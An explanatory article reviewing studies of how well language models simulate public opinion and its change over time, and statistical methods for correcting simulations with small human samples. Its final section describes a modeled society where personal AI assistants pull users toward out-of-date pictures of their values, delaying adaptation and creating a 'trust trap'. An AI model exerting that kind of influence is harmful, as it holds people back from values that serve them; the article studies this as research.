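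Researchers often summarize the answers on a two-axis map named after the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and uses questions about the importance of God, obedience in children and abortion, among others. The other runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values such as tolerance and political participation, and uses questions on topics such as trust, happiness and homosexuality. To place a country, the researchers expressed each of its average answers in standard deviations from the mean of all respondents, then averaged the results for each axis. Countries are on average 0.40 units from the center of the map.

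The models estimated what share of a population would give each answer. One prompt named only the country ("adults living in Argentina"), and another added the year of a survey ("in 2017"). The researchers asked every question ten times, averaged the estimates and placed the averages on the same map.

| Language model | Distance from latest surveyed position | Average lag behind latest survey | Share of real movement |
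|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.15 | 4.5 years | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.18 | 7.0 years | 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.19 | 6.0 years | 58% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.24 | 4.7 years | 68% |

The distances are for prompts that named the country but not the year. They are fairly small compared with the errors of 0.49 to 0.62 units when the prompt named neither. Thailand, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan were among the five countries with the largest errors.

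To estimate the lag, the researchers took the 36 countries that had moved noticeably and looked for the survey wave closest to each undated answer. The latest wave was the closest for only 36 percent of these countries with Claude, and for 58 percent with Qwen.

This measure probably exaggerates the lag. Suppose a country's surveys took place in 2006, 2012 and 2018, and a model's errors are random. An error that puts the country nearest its 2012 position counts as a six-year lag, but an error that puts it beyond its 2018 position counts as no lag, because there is no later survey to match. The average lag would therefore be above zero even if the model had no tendency to describe the past. Averaged over all 36 countries, every model's answers were closest to the latest wave, though Claude's only barely. Some lag is likely, since a model's training text ends before its release, but the length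 of the lag is uncertain.

The last column of the table compares how far a country moved between its first and last surveys with how far the model's dated answers for that country moved. The figures are medians for the ten countries that moved in a clear direction, including Germany, Brazil and Turkey. In Russia, Colombia, the Philippines and Cyprus, which had hardly changed, the typical movement in the models' answers was 1.2 to 1.8 times the real movement. Four countries are too few to establish a pattern, but a hospital that relied on such a model could both underestimate a large shift and react to one that hadn't happened.

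### How a general trend can look like tracking

The models seemed to do better on direction. In 83 to 92 percent of the countries that had moved, the model's movement was less than 90 degrees from the real one. However, nearly all the countries moved toward secular and self-expression values over this period, so a rule that moved every country in that direction would score well without using any information about individual countries.

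Daryani and colleagues therefore tested whether the models got the timing of changes right. Suppose a country moved toward secular values between 2000 and 2010, and equally far toward self-expression between 2010 and 2020. Model X gets both steps right, while Model Y moves the country diagonally in both decades, partly toward secular values and partly toward self-expression. The table gives the cosine of the angle between two movements as a measure of their agreement in direction. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

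| | Whole period | Each decade, steps in the right order | Each decade, steps swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Model Y | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Over the whole period, X and Y look equally good. Swapping the steps ruins X's agreement but doesn't affect Y's, because Y's answers contain no information about the order of the changes.

The researchers shuffled the real models' steps in this way and subtracted the average agreement after shuffling from the agreement in the right order. The difference was 0.12 for Gemini, 0.09 for Claude, 0.05 for GPT and 0.00 for Qwen, and only Gemini's and Claude's were significantly above zero. Qwen had shown the largest share of the movement, so a model can move countries about the right distance without getting the timing right. Gemini was the only model to pass in every version of the analysis.

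If a country moved steadily in a straight line, swapping the steps in the test would make no difference even for a perfect model, so the low scores are weak evidence that the models lack information about timing.

Countries whose values reversed direction are a harder test, because a model that follows the general trend gets them wrong. The researchers identified six: India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe. They also considered Vietnam but dropped it because a different index of the same values showed it moving in nearly a straight line. A model counted as reproducing a reversal if its path turned by at least 120 degrees at the same survey and its steps before and after the turn added up to at least half the combined length of the real ones.

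The models did this in 4 of 24 cases. In three others, the turn was sharp enough but the steps were too short. For example, Claude's simulation of Zimbabwe turned by 150 degrees, close to the real 146, but covered only 19 percent of the distance. The seven sharp turns may not reflect much knowledge, because two steps in random directions make a turn of at least 120 degrees a third of the time, which would be eight of 24 cases.

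### Changes in the answers to single questions

A country's position on the map combines answers to many questions, so opposite changes can cancel out. In *ChronoCulture*, Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026) examined questions one at a time. They collected 10,360 pairs of survey results from 72 countries, each covering one question in one country in two different years. Six language models predicted the answer percentages for both years.

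The researchers compared whole distributions because the most common answer can stay the same even when opinion changes a lot. In Bangladesh, the share of people who called army rule "very bad" fell from 70 percent in 1996 to 39 percent in 2018, but "very bad" was still the most common answer. The most common answer also stayed the same in 68 percent of the pairs in which opinion had shifted, so a test that asked models only for that answer would have missed those shifts.

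Saha and colleagues left out the quarter of questions on which each model had done worst when the prompt gave no year, so that ignorance of a country would not be mistaken for ignorance of change. Even so, the predictions for the two years were usually too similar. In 80 to 87 percent of pairs where opinion had changed at least moderately, the predictions for both years were closer to the real answers from just one of them. Each prediction was closer to the answers from its own year in only 9 to 15 percent. When the real change was larger, the models got its direction right more often but predicted a smaller share of it.

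Adding the year to the prompt improved 20 to 44 percent of the predictions and made about as many worse. It helped on average only when opinion had changed a lot and the prompt named the earlier year. Daryani and colleagues likewise found almost no benefit from naming the year of the latest survey. They point out that the models may still contain information about the past. If so, a date in the prompt isn't enough to bring it out.

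Accuracy also varied by topic. For large changes in opinion on family and life priorities, the models predicted the right direction 82 to 94 percent of the time. For democracy and social inequality, they were right about half the time, no better than chance. Democracy had been one of the easiest topics when opinion was stable. The models got both years approximately right for 71 percent of the stable pairs, but for only 17 percent of those with large changes. A hospital that checked a simulation on questions with stable answers could therefore badly misjudge how the simulation would perform when opinion changed.

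### An election campaign, day by day

Surveys several years apart can't show whether a model would track changes that happen within weeks. Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026), in *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, studied this using answers that Cen and other colleagues had collected from language models almost daily during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The models predicted what share of voters would have a favorable opinion of Kamala Harris and of Donald Trump. Parikh and colleagues compared these predictions with five polls taken between July and October.

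All nine versions with usable answers overestimated how many people viewed Harris favorably. The median prediction was about 60 percent, 10 to 15 points above the average poll, and two models predicted more than 80 percent. The predictions for Trump were closer, and whether they were too high or too low depended on the poll. Many models gave the same answer for days in a row, and GPT-4o's prediction for Trump never changed. Versions with internet access changed their answers more often but weren't consistently more accurate.

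This is good evidence that the models were wrong about the level of support, but weaker evidence that they failed to track changes in it. Every day the models had to predict the same future event, an exit poll after the election, and a good forecaster might also have given much the same answer from one day to the next. The five polls also covered different groups, such as all adults or likely voters, so some of the differences between them don't reflect changes over time. The models date from 2024, and newer ones with better search tools may do better.

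### The same comments, read by people and by models

Population surveys don't show how one person would respond to an argument. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 391 people in the UK, covering universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. On each topic, participants rated a statement on a five-point scale, read three comments from an online debating forum, and rated the statement again. They also ranked how convincing the comments were.

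Six language models then simulated every participant. Each prompt included the person's starting view, familiarity with the topic, demographic facts and answers to a short personality test, along with the same three comments. The model predicted the person's final view and ranking.

For five of the six models, predictions were not significantly too high or too low on average. But this would also be true of a model that was too high for half the people and too low for the other half. The average error for an individual was 0.64 points for the best model and 0.90 for the worst. The simplest baseline is to predict that nobody changes their view, which would beat every model if people moved by less than 0.64 points on average.

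The models changed their stance more often than people did, but usually by just one point, while people who changed their view moved further. Most of the models also gave too many neutral answers and too few strong ones. The models' rankings of the comments were almost unrelated to those of the people they were simulating. People disagreed about which comments were convincing, but each model tended to rank the same comments highly no matter whom it was simulating.

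The wording of the statement also influenced some models in ways it didn't influence people. When Gemini 3 Flash simulated people who had seen a statement in favor of a basic income, their support fell by 0.54 points after the comments, but it hardly changed for those who had seen a statement against it. Real participants' support fell by about the same amount for both wordings (0.43 and 0.36 points).

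Knowing each person's real starting view made the biggest difference. In a further test, the models had to guess this view from the other information, and they guessed too few strong views. All six models' predictions of the final views from these guesses were significantly biased. Removing the demographic facts, the personality scores or both had no consistent effect in the three models tested this way. A hospital that wants to simulate how its stakeholders would react to new information would therefore have to ask them for their current views rather than rely on their age, education and personality.

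No group rated the statements twice without reading comments in between, so some of the change among the real participants may have been the ordinary variation in how people answer the same question twice. The experiment also covered a single step lasting a few minutes, so it can't show whether a simulated person would change over years as a real one does.

### How small errors add up

Researchers often run such steps in sequence. In a simulated debate, agents repeatedly read each other's messages, revise their views and write new messages. Pohl and colleagues warn of "simulation drift", in which each round begins with the errors of the one before. By the second round, the agents no longer start from real people's views, which the models needed to do well.

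Suppose that in each round, 90 percent of real people with a strong view keep it, compared with 70 percent of simulated people, and that nobody who gives up a strong view returns to it.

| Still hold a strong view | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 90% | 73% | 59% |
| Simulated people | 70% | 34% | 17% |

A gap of 20 points grows to 42. The gap could grow faster in a debate, because agents with milder views would also write milder messages for the others to read. But Pohl and colleagues tested only one round, so how quickly real simulations drift is unknown.

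Simulated people can also appear to change when nothing has happened to them. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) compares simulated respondents with people who answered the same questions twice, ten days apart. The real people's answers crossed the midpoint of the scale in 8.1 percent of cases. With one language model, existing simulation methods produced rates of 14.9 to 18.1 percent. A researcher using such a panel to study value change would find about twice as many switches as among real people, even if nobody's values had changed. The paper's new method reduced the rate to 7.4 percent, so this fault can be corrected. However, a realistic rate doesn't show that the right people switch, or that they switch for the right reasons.

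### Stable agents in a distorted society

*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) reports the opposite problem in a simulated society of about 1,200 agents. Each agent had the demographics of one real participant in the World Values Survey and a position on the two axes of the cultural map, based on that person's answers. The agents had about six conversations each, on topics such as retirement age, fair prices for farmers and the cost of university. After each conversation, a language model added a summary to the agent's memory. Another model judged which values the agents expressed.

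The researchers ran the simulated society with three language models. An agent counted as expressing its assigned values only if it clearly leaned toward them.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressed their assigned values at the start | 44% | 45% | 32% |
| Drifted later | 1.9% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Moderate on both axes at the end (assigned: 19.8%) | 13.0% | 7.7% | 6.6% |
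| Traditional and survival-oriented at the end (assigned: 10.3%) | 18.4% | 37.2% | 39.2% |

Few agents drifted, but the society as a whole ended up far from the real distribution. This could happen because the study measured drift from an agent's first two conversations, so an agent that expressed the wrong values from the beginning and never changed counted as stable. Real people's values are also fairly stable, but most of the agents kept values that their real counterparts didn't have.

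The drift figures are probably also too low, because the researchers compared each agent's first two conversations with its whole history, which includes those two. Each agent had about six conversations, so the first two made up roughly a third of that history.

The topics may explain part of the shift toward survival values. Most were about jobs, prices or benefits, and even someone who cares a lot about self-expression will talk about economic security when the subject is unemployment pay. The judging model's ratings may therefore partly reflect the topic rather than the speaker's values.

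Demographic details seem to have made agents less likely to express their assigned values. In a smaller run with 82 agents, the researchers gave each agent its values but no demographic facts. With GPT-4o, 71 percent of the agents expressed their assigned values, compared with 68 percent with Gemini and 39 percent with Gemma. The comparison with the larger run isn't exact, because the smaller one included every combination of values equally often. But it suggests that models partly replaced the assigned values with those they associate with a demographic profile, such as an older farmer from a particular country. Agents instructed to be persuasive were also less likely to express their assigned values.

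### Filling gaps in old surveys

Models have estimated change much better when they could learn from surveys taken before, during and after the year when a question wasn't asked. Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, used the General Social Survey, in which Kiley and Vaisey had looked for lasting change. Most of its questions appear in only one or two years, so many trends have gaps. The data covered 68,846 people and 3,699 questions between 1972 and 2021.

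Their method predicts respondents' answers without asking a language model to play a person. A small language model converts the wording of each question into a list of numbers, so that similar questions have similar lists. Training then gives each respondent and each survey year its own list, and another network combines the three lists to predict whether that respondent would agree. Averaging these predictions, with weights that make the sample representative, gives an estimate for the population.

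Kim and Lee tested the method by removing about a tenth of the question-year combinations from the training data and predicting the share of people who had agreed in each.

| Position of the missing year | Average error |
|---|---|
| Between years in which the survey asked the question | 3.4 points |
| Before the first such year | 4.6 points |
| After the last such year | 4.9 points |

Overall, 74 percent of these estimates were within 5 points of the real figure. When the researchers removed a question from every year, only 17.5 percent were that close. The estimates also followed other organizations' polls. The General Social Survey asked one question about same-sex marriage only between 2006 and 2018, and the estimates for earlier years showed the same gradual rise in support that those polls had recorded since 1992.

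The model had seen other answers from the years after the last survey, so its error for those years is less encouraging for predicting future values than it looks. When the researchers removed the 2018 answers about same-sex marriage, the model still trained on what the same people had said that year about religion, sex and politics, which reveals a lot about a person's view of marriage. In a further test, mixing up the lists for the years hardly reduced the accuracy of individual predictions, while mixing up the lists for the respondents reduced it a great deal. Most of what the model learned about a year therefore came from the people interviewed in that year, and no such interviews exist yet for a future year like 2030.

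Having surveys on both sides of a gap also limits how wrong an estimate can be. Suppose support for counting a patient's children was 40 percent in 2020 and 60 percent in 2026. If support never fell in between, the 2023 figure must be between 40 and 60 percent, so a guess of 50 is at most 10 points off. Extending the same trend to 2032 gives 80 percent, which is 20 points too high if support stays at 60 and 30 points too high if it falls back to 50. The earlier surveys don't rule out such a fall, and reversals are the kind of change that language models reproduced least often on the cultural map.

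When filling gaps in survey data, a separate trend line for each question did about as well as Kim and Lee's language model method if the question had more than two years of data. Their method was most useful for questions with only one earlier survey, which isn't enough to fit a trend line. Its average error on those questions was 5.1 points.

A hospital could use this approach if it had surveyed people every few years and left out some questions each time. It would need at least a small number of new interviews to estimate what people will think in a year it hasn't surveyed, and it could also use those interviews to correct the model's other predictions.

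## How can a small human sample correct a simulation?

Suppose the hospital wants to know what share of its 20,000 stakeholders think a patient's children should count. It has basic facts about all of them, such as age and education, and a model that predicts each person's answer from these facts. The predictions may be too high or too low on average, but the hospital can estimate the average error by asking a few hundred randomly chosen stakeholders.

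### Predict everyone, then correct

Prediction-powered inference combines the human sample with the simulation. If a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, a person's error is their actual answer minus the prediction.

Estimate = average prediction for everyone + average error in the human sample

Suppose the predictions average 0.60 across all 20,000 people. In a random sample of 400 of them, the people's actual answers average 0.48, while the predictions for those same 400 average 0.58.

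Estimate = 0.60 + (0.48 − 0.58) = 0.50

The result is higher than the sample's own average of 0.48 because the model predicted less support among the 400 people sampled than among everyone. The hospital probably drew slightly too many people of the kinds who tend to say no.

The model can be biased because the correction cancels the bias. If every prediction were 0.10 higher, the calculation would be 0.70 + (0.48 − 0.68), which is still 0.50. The model's average error in a random sample differs from its average error in the whole population only by chance. But the hospital must not train the model on the same answers it uses for the correction, because the errors would look smaller than they are.

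The name dates from 2023, but the idea is older. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) explains that the calculation follows a classical survey method called the difference estimator. Sociologists who combine human answers with a language model's predictions in this way call the approach a "mixed subjects design".

### What the predictions are worth

The benefit is precision. The variance of an ordinary survey average, which measures how much it would differ from one random sample to the next, is the variance of people's answers divided by the number of people asked. The corrected estimate has two sources of variance:

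Variance = variance of predictions / size of the large file + variance of errors / size of the human sample

The first part disappears if the file lists the whole population, and is tiny if the file is very large. The second part is smaller than the variance of an ordinary survey average if the errors vary less than the answers do. Researchers call the share of variation that the predictions explain R-squared (R²). If the predictions are on the right scale, the errors have 1 − R² times the variance of the answers, so the corrected sample is as precise as a larger one:

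Effective sample size = people asked / (1 − R²)

| R² | Effective size of a sample of 400 | Gain | 95 percent margin of error near 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 0% | ±4.9 points |
| 0.10 | 444 | 11% | ±4.7 points |
| 0.20 | 500 | 25% | ±4.4 points |
| 0.40 | 667 | 67% | ±3.8 points |

Badly scaled predictions can make the estimate worse. Suppose a language model's yes-or-no answers vary as much as people's do but correlate with them at only 0.3. The differences between the model's answers and people's then have 1.4 times the variance of people's answers (1 + 1 − 2 × 0.3), so 400 interviews combined with the model give an estimate only as precise as 286 interviews would without it.

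The remedy is to rely on the predictions less. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, describe a version with a multiplier, λ:

Estimate = human average + λ × (average prediction for everyone − average prediction in the human sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and λ = 0 gives the plain human average. The best value of λ is the covariance of answers and predictions divided by the variance of the predictions. For this language model it is 0.3, which makes the estimate from 400 interviews as precise as a plain average of 440. The hospital has to estimate λ from its human sample, so the value will be unreliable if the sample is very small.

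To correct an average, the hospital needs the predictions that best match individuals, even if those predictions don't look like a real population. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi, 2026) compared language models with conventional statistical models on a European survey of attitudes to AI. The conventional models predicted individuals best, although their predictions varied much less than people's answers. Some language models' predictions had a more realistic spread but matched individuals less well.

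### Gains in two large American surveys

Wei and Zhu tested the method on 83 outcomes, 46 from a national health survey and 37 from the General Social Survey. Their large file was a sample of over three million people from the American Community Survey, which records facts such as age, education, occupation and income but not the outcomes. The table shows the average gain in effective sample size when estimating a mean.

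| Source of the predictions | Health | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical model trained on earlier years of the survey | 12.2% | 7.5% |
| Statistical model trained on other people in the same survey | 9.8% | 6.5% |
| Best language model | 2.6% | 2.8% |

Gains varied widely around the averages. They reached about 35 percent for self-rated health and more than 20 percent for views on legalizing marijuana, but many political and social attitudes depend only weakly on demographic facts. Gains were usually smaller for relationships between variables, such as the difference between men and women after adjusting for age, education and race. Wei and Zhu used all predictions at full strength, and the language models might have done somewhat better with a tuned λ.

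A test of the correction treated the whole health survey as a population and repeatedly drew a tenth of it as a sample. The corrected estimates were off by at most 0.006 standard deviations on average, compared with up to 0.049 for predictions alone.

These gains reduce the cost of a survey only slightly. If the hospital needs the precision of 400 interviews, a gain of 7.5 percent reduces the number it must conduct to 372, and a gain of 2.8 percent reduces it to 389. A large national survey benefits more. For the General Social Survey, with 3,544 respondents, a 7.5 percent gain is worth about 270 interviews. Predictions would have to explain half of the variation to halve the number of interviews. Digital twins might come closer to that, but the hospital wouldn't have twins of most people on its list.

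Language models are more useful when a question is new and nobody has answers to train on. For self-rated health, predictions from GPT-5-mini correlated with people's answers at 0.44. A statistical model reached 0.33 after training on 100 answers and 0.46 after training on 1,000. Self-rated health is unusually predictable, so the language model's advantage may be smaller for a question about kidneys.

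### How many people is a language model worth?

Sometimes the hospital has only simulated answers to a new question but has human answers to older ones. In *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) use the older questions to decide how many simulated answers the hospital may count.

In one of their examples, 40 percent of real people would say yes, compared with 60 percent of simulated people. If exactly 60 percent of the simulated answers are yes, the usual 95 percent confidence interval, a range meant to contain the true value 95 percent of the time, is as shown in the table.

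| Simulated answers | Confidence interval | Contains the true 0.40? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 to 0.90 | Yes |
| 100 | 0.50 to 0.70 | No |
| 1,000 | 0.57 to 0.63 | No |

More simulated answers reduce the random variation in the simulation but not its bias, so the interval narrows around the wrong number. The hospital therefore has to limit how many it uses. It computes intervals from 1, 2, 3 and more simulated answers to each of a set of older questions, and counts how often the intervals for each number of answers miss the human average. It then chooses the largest number for which misses stay rare at that number and every smaller one. For 95 percent intervals, the limit is misses on 2.5 percent of the older questions rather than 5 percent, because the human averages are themselves estimates, and their random error can leave about half of the misses uncounted.

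Huang and colleagues compare a language model to a call center with a hidden pool of real people. Each call reaches one of them at random, so after enough calls, further calls only reach the same people again. The limit on simulated answers can be used to estimate the size of the pool. They double the variance in their intervals to allow for the model's bias, so they divide the limit by two to estimate the number of people.

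They tested eight language models on 385 questions about American opinions and on 412 school mathematics questions, which the models answered as if they were students. On opinions, GPT-4o's answers were as informative as those of about 58 people, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked next. On mathematics, the equivalent was about 20 people or fewer for every model. GPT-5 mini ranked below the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo on opinions, so a more capable model isn't necessarily a better stand-in for the public. All eight models are old by now, and a hospital would have to repeat the test with its own model and questions.

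Even 58 real people would give a margin of error of about 13 percentage points on a yes-or-no question, and 58 is probably too generous a figure for GPT-4o. The researchers used a cautious formula that allows an error of at least 0.36 for 58 people, on a scale from −1 to 1. Their method of setting this limit implies that GPT-4o exceeded it on roughly one question in 40, while an average of 58 real people would almost never do so. By comparison, the digital twins of Peng and colleagues were worth only about ten people for estimating an average. The figure of 58 is therefore better for comparing models than for planning a survey.

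### Mixing human and simulated answers

If the hospital has a few human answers to the new question, it can add simulated ones at a lower weight. Suppose 50 people average 0.48 and 200 simulated respondents average 0.60. At a weight of 0.2 each, the simulated answers count as 40 people:

(50 × 0.48 + 40 × 0.60) / (50 + 40) = 0.53

This method pulls the human average toward the simulated one. Unlike prediction-powered inference, it doesn't remove the simulation's bias, so the hospital has to keep the pull small enough for the intervals to stay reliable. In *Learning a Size-Weight Frontier for Synthetic-Augmented Inference*, Huang and Wang (2026) again use older questions to find the largest number of simulated answers that keeps the intervals reliable at each weight.

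A test of this method used 235 questions from the World Values Survey, with 10 to 50 human answers to each question and up to 200 simulated ones. The intervals contained the true average at least 90 percent of the time, as intended, and were about 34 to 53 percent narrower than intervals from the human answers alone.

That comparison makes the simulated answers look more valuable than they are. The researchers used the same kind of cautious formula, which gives an interval covering nearly the whole scale with only 10 human answers. With 50 human answers and no simulated ones, the usual formula would give a much narrower interval than the improved one. The test therefore shows that older questions can set safe limits, but not that simulated answers save many interviews.

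### When people change and the model doesn't

A correction describes the gap between people and a model at one time. Suppose support for counting children falls from 0.50 to 0.40 in a year, while the model's predictions stay the same.

| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| People's real average | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Average prediction | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Correct adjustment | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| Estimate with last year's adjustment | 0.50 | 0.50 |

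This year's estimate is wrong by 0.10. If last year's adjustment came from 400 people, the hospital would report a range of roughly 0.45 to 0.55, which looks precise but does not include the true value. This is a realistic danger because language models often lag behind changes in society.

The correction can also fail when people's views stay the same but the model changes. If a new version predicts 0.52 instead of 0.60, last year's adjustment of −0.10 gives 0.42, although support is still 0.50. The hospital can avoid this by running the new version on last year's respondents and recalculating the adjustment from their saved answers.

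Limits based on older questions have the same weakness. Suppose the simulation's average is 0.55 and the hospital treats it as a sample of 58 people, so the interval runs from 0.42 to 0.68. That contains last year's 0.50 but not this year's 0.40. Both studies assume that the new question comes from the same collection as the older ones. Their guarantees also hold only on average across questions, so the failures could be concentrated on questions where opinion is changing. Huang and Wang leave methods for such shifts to future work. The hospital could at least include older questions whose answers changed, and check whether limits set with one year's answers would have worked the next year.

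Old answers can still help predict current ones, as long as new answers correct the predictions. The best predictors in Wei and Zhu's study had learned from earlier years of the same surveys. For the hospital, the best predictor may be a person's own previous answer. Suppose 5,000 people answered last year, and their answers correlate at 0.7 with what they would say now. If the hospital asks a random 400 of them again and chooses λ well, its estimate will be about as precise as one based on 730 new interviews alone. But the estimate covers only people who were stakeholders last year, so newcomers need a separate sample.

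If the old answers have become poor predictors, the hospital can train on the new ones instead. It could divide the 400 people into five groups, train a model on four, predict the fifth group's answers, and repeat until every person has a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on their answer.

It could also use other questions in the same survey to learn how the model's predictions relate to people's answers, and then correct the result with answers to the question at hand. Emmenegger and colleagues prove that in large samples this beats a well-chosen λ only if the relationship is curved, for example if the model exaggerates only strong opinions. They suggest the approach could also work across dates, but they studied only one.

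### How often to ask again, and whom

How often the hospital should draw a new sample depends on how fast opinion changes. Suppose it can afford 400 interviews a year. It could do them all at once, or do 100 each quarter and base the correction on only the latest 100. The table shows the combined error from sampling and from an outdated correction just before the next survey, assuming that the simulation's predictions neither change nor make the estimate more precise.

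| Speed of change | Typical error, 400 people once a year | Typical error, 100 people every quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point a year | 2.7 points | 5.0 points |
| 10 points a year | 10.3 points | 5.6 points |

Quarterly samples are much better when opinion moves quickly and worse when it hardly moves. The hospital won't know in advance how fast opinion will move, but it can start with frequent small samples and pool them if the corrections stay similar.

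A small sample can miss a change, however. If the old correction came from 400 people and opinion has since moved by 10 points, a new sample of 100 would show a statistically significant difference less than half the time. A new sample of 400 would show one about four times in five. A nonsignificant result from a small check is therefore weak evidence that the old correction still works.

Wei and Zhu suggest shifting interviews toward the questions and groups that a model predicts poorly. The hospital can do this if it still selects people at random within each group and weights the groups by their real size. It should also calculate the error separately for each group it cares about. Suppose the model's estimate is 0.20 too high for younger people and correct for an equal number of older people. Subtracting the average error of 0.10 from every prediction corrects the overall average, but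 leaves the estimate 0.10 too high for younger people and makes it 0.10 too low for older people. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) cites an experiment in which a correction for the whole population increased the error for women by 58.5 percent.

People who decline to take part are a harder problem. Tigre and Souto's method requires a list of everyone the hospital invited, with the same information about those who answered and those who didn't. It predicts an answer for everyone on the list, then corrects the estimate using the differences between respondents' actual and predicted answers. These differences count more for respondents whose peers rarely reply. In simulations, the estimate had little bias if the researchers had correctly modeled either who replies or how people answer.

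The method fails when people's opinions affect whether they reply. Tigre and Souto took real 0-to-100 ratings of the American political parties and hid some of them based on the ratings themselves. The corrected averages were off by 5.3 to 5.7 points, and the 95 percent intervals almost never contained the true average. The hospital could easily have this problem if parents who feel strongly about the issue are the most likely to answer.

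### When to trust, correct or discard a simulation

Tigre and Souto also propose rules for deciding what to do with a simulation. They designed the rules for companies that simulate consumers, but a hospital could use them too.

| Check | Continue | Be cautious | Discard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the simulated sample that is still effective after weighting it to match the real population | Over 10% | 1–10% | Under 1% |
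| Lowest correlation between language models' rankings of groups | Over 0.80 | 0.50–0.80 | Under 0.50 |
| Slope relating real answers to simulated ones, in each group | 0.5 to 1.5 | Outside this range | Opposite sign to the overall slope |

The first two checks need no human answers, so they can rule out a simulation but can't justify trusting it. To justify trusting it, the hospital needs human answers to similar questions, and the result applies only to those questions, that population, that version of the model and that time. Correcting a simulation also requires the list of invited people and a good reason to believe that opinions didn't affect who replied. Without these, the hospital should collect better data or discard the simulation.

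The thresholds are working defaults, and the paper isn't consistent about the slope. The table follows the paper's summary of the rules, but elsewhere the paper recommends discarding the simulation for any group with a slope outside 0.5 to 1.5. The two versions conflict in one of the paper's examples, a test of digital twins shopping for groceries. The twins passed for the full sample, buying 43.1 percent of the time compared with 44.1 percent for real people. But the slopes for high-income shoppers were only 0.21 to 0.28, so the summary calls for correcting the simulation for that group, while the other passage calls for discarding it.

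Agreement between language models is weak evidence that they are right, because they can share the same errors. Three models ranked Democrats, independents and Republicans in the same order by warmth toward the Democratic Party, but they estimated Democrats' average rating of the party at 55, 84 and 90, when the real figure was 73.

A more serious flaw for tracking values is that the slope doesn't depend on the average level of the answers. If every real answer fell by 0.10, the slope would stay the same and the simulation would still pass. The hospital should therefore also check whether the average error has changed since the last human sample.

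If a simulation fails, the hospital can still use the plain average from its human sample, as long as the sample is representative. It loses only the extra precision from the simulation. For a sample of 400 people and the average gains that Wei and Zhu measured, that precision is equivalent to between 10 and 49 interviews.

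## What can simulation show about situations that have not happened yet?

A human sample can correct a simulation only if people have already experienced the situation being simulated. A hospital can't survey its stakeholders about how they feel after a law that hasn't passed. But it can test its methods for tracking values on an invented change in values, as researchers do with artificial users, because it then knows what change the methods should detect.

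Suppose the hospital surveys its stakeholders every year and weights the answers with a discount factor of 0.7. For many years, 60 percent have said that a patient's children should count. Then the state guarantees care for orphaned children, and support immediately drops to 40 percent.

| Surveys since the drop | Hospital's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 14 points |
| 2 | 50% | 10 points |
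| 3 | 47% | 7 points |
| 4 | 45% | 5 points |

If the hospital needs to be within 5 points after two surveys, its procedure fails under these assumptions. The hospital could add a rule for dropping old answers after a major event. But it hasn't learned whether such a law would lower support by 20 points, by 2 points or at all. Passing wouldn't have shown that the procedure is safe in general, because it might still fail after a reversal or a split between regions. The simulated juries from three centuries were also a test of this kind.

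### People and assistants that change together

In that example, the AI has no effect on how people change. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modeled a society in which everyone has a personal AI assistant that may affect them. The model has three main variables, each a list of 60 numbers:

- V is what a person values.
- M is the assistant's picture of what that person values.
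- E is the set of values that would serve the person best under current conditions.

At each step, they change as follows:

New M = M + λ(V − M)

New V = V + w(E − V) + α(M − V) + influence of friends + random variation

Here λ is how fast the assistant learns about the person, w is how fast the person adapts to conditions, and α is how strongly the assistant pulls the person toward its picture of them. The researchers call α "alignment strength", but note that it could also be seen as a type of AI influence. The assistant only pulls people back toward what it has learned about them, which is always a little out of date, and never suggests anything new.

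If conditions change at a steady pace, the person's values end up a fixed number of steps behind:

Person's lag = (1 / w) × (1 + α / λ)

The table uses the paper's default of 0.05 for w. The second row also has its defaults for α and λ.

| Assistant's pull (α) | Assistant's learning rate (λ) | Person's lag | Assistant's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | 20 steps | – |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 steps | 50 steps |
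| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 steps | 130 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 steps | 42 steps |

The default assistant doubles the lag, and a more influential one makes it six times as long. Faster learning removes much of the added lag. The assistant's picture of the person trails them by 1/λ steps no matter how strongly it influences them, so people can't tell from how well it fits them how much it is holding them back. The model also assumes that people use an assistant more when it fits them well, so they keep using it even when both are far behind. The researchers call this a "trust trap".

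The researchers also tested sudden shocks in simulations. They moved E by 0.8 units in a random direction and counted the steps until people's average well-being returned to 90 percent of its earlier level. Recovery took longer as α rose, and it was especially slow when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1. After a larger shock of 1.5 units, a population with α at 0.1 recovered quickly, while one with α at 0.5 was still poorly adapted when the run ended 120 steps later.

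Tomašev and colleagues prove that their basic model always settles into a stable state. If everyone faces the same conditions and these stop changing, people eventually reach the new values. The strongly influenced population, which they describe as trapped, therefore faces a long delay but is not permanently stuck. With the default w and λ, the equations imply that people close half the gap to the new values in about 14 steps without an assistant, 25 steps with α at 0.1 and 80 steps with α at 0.5.

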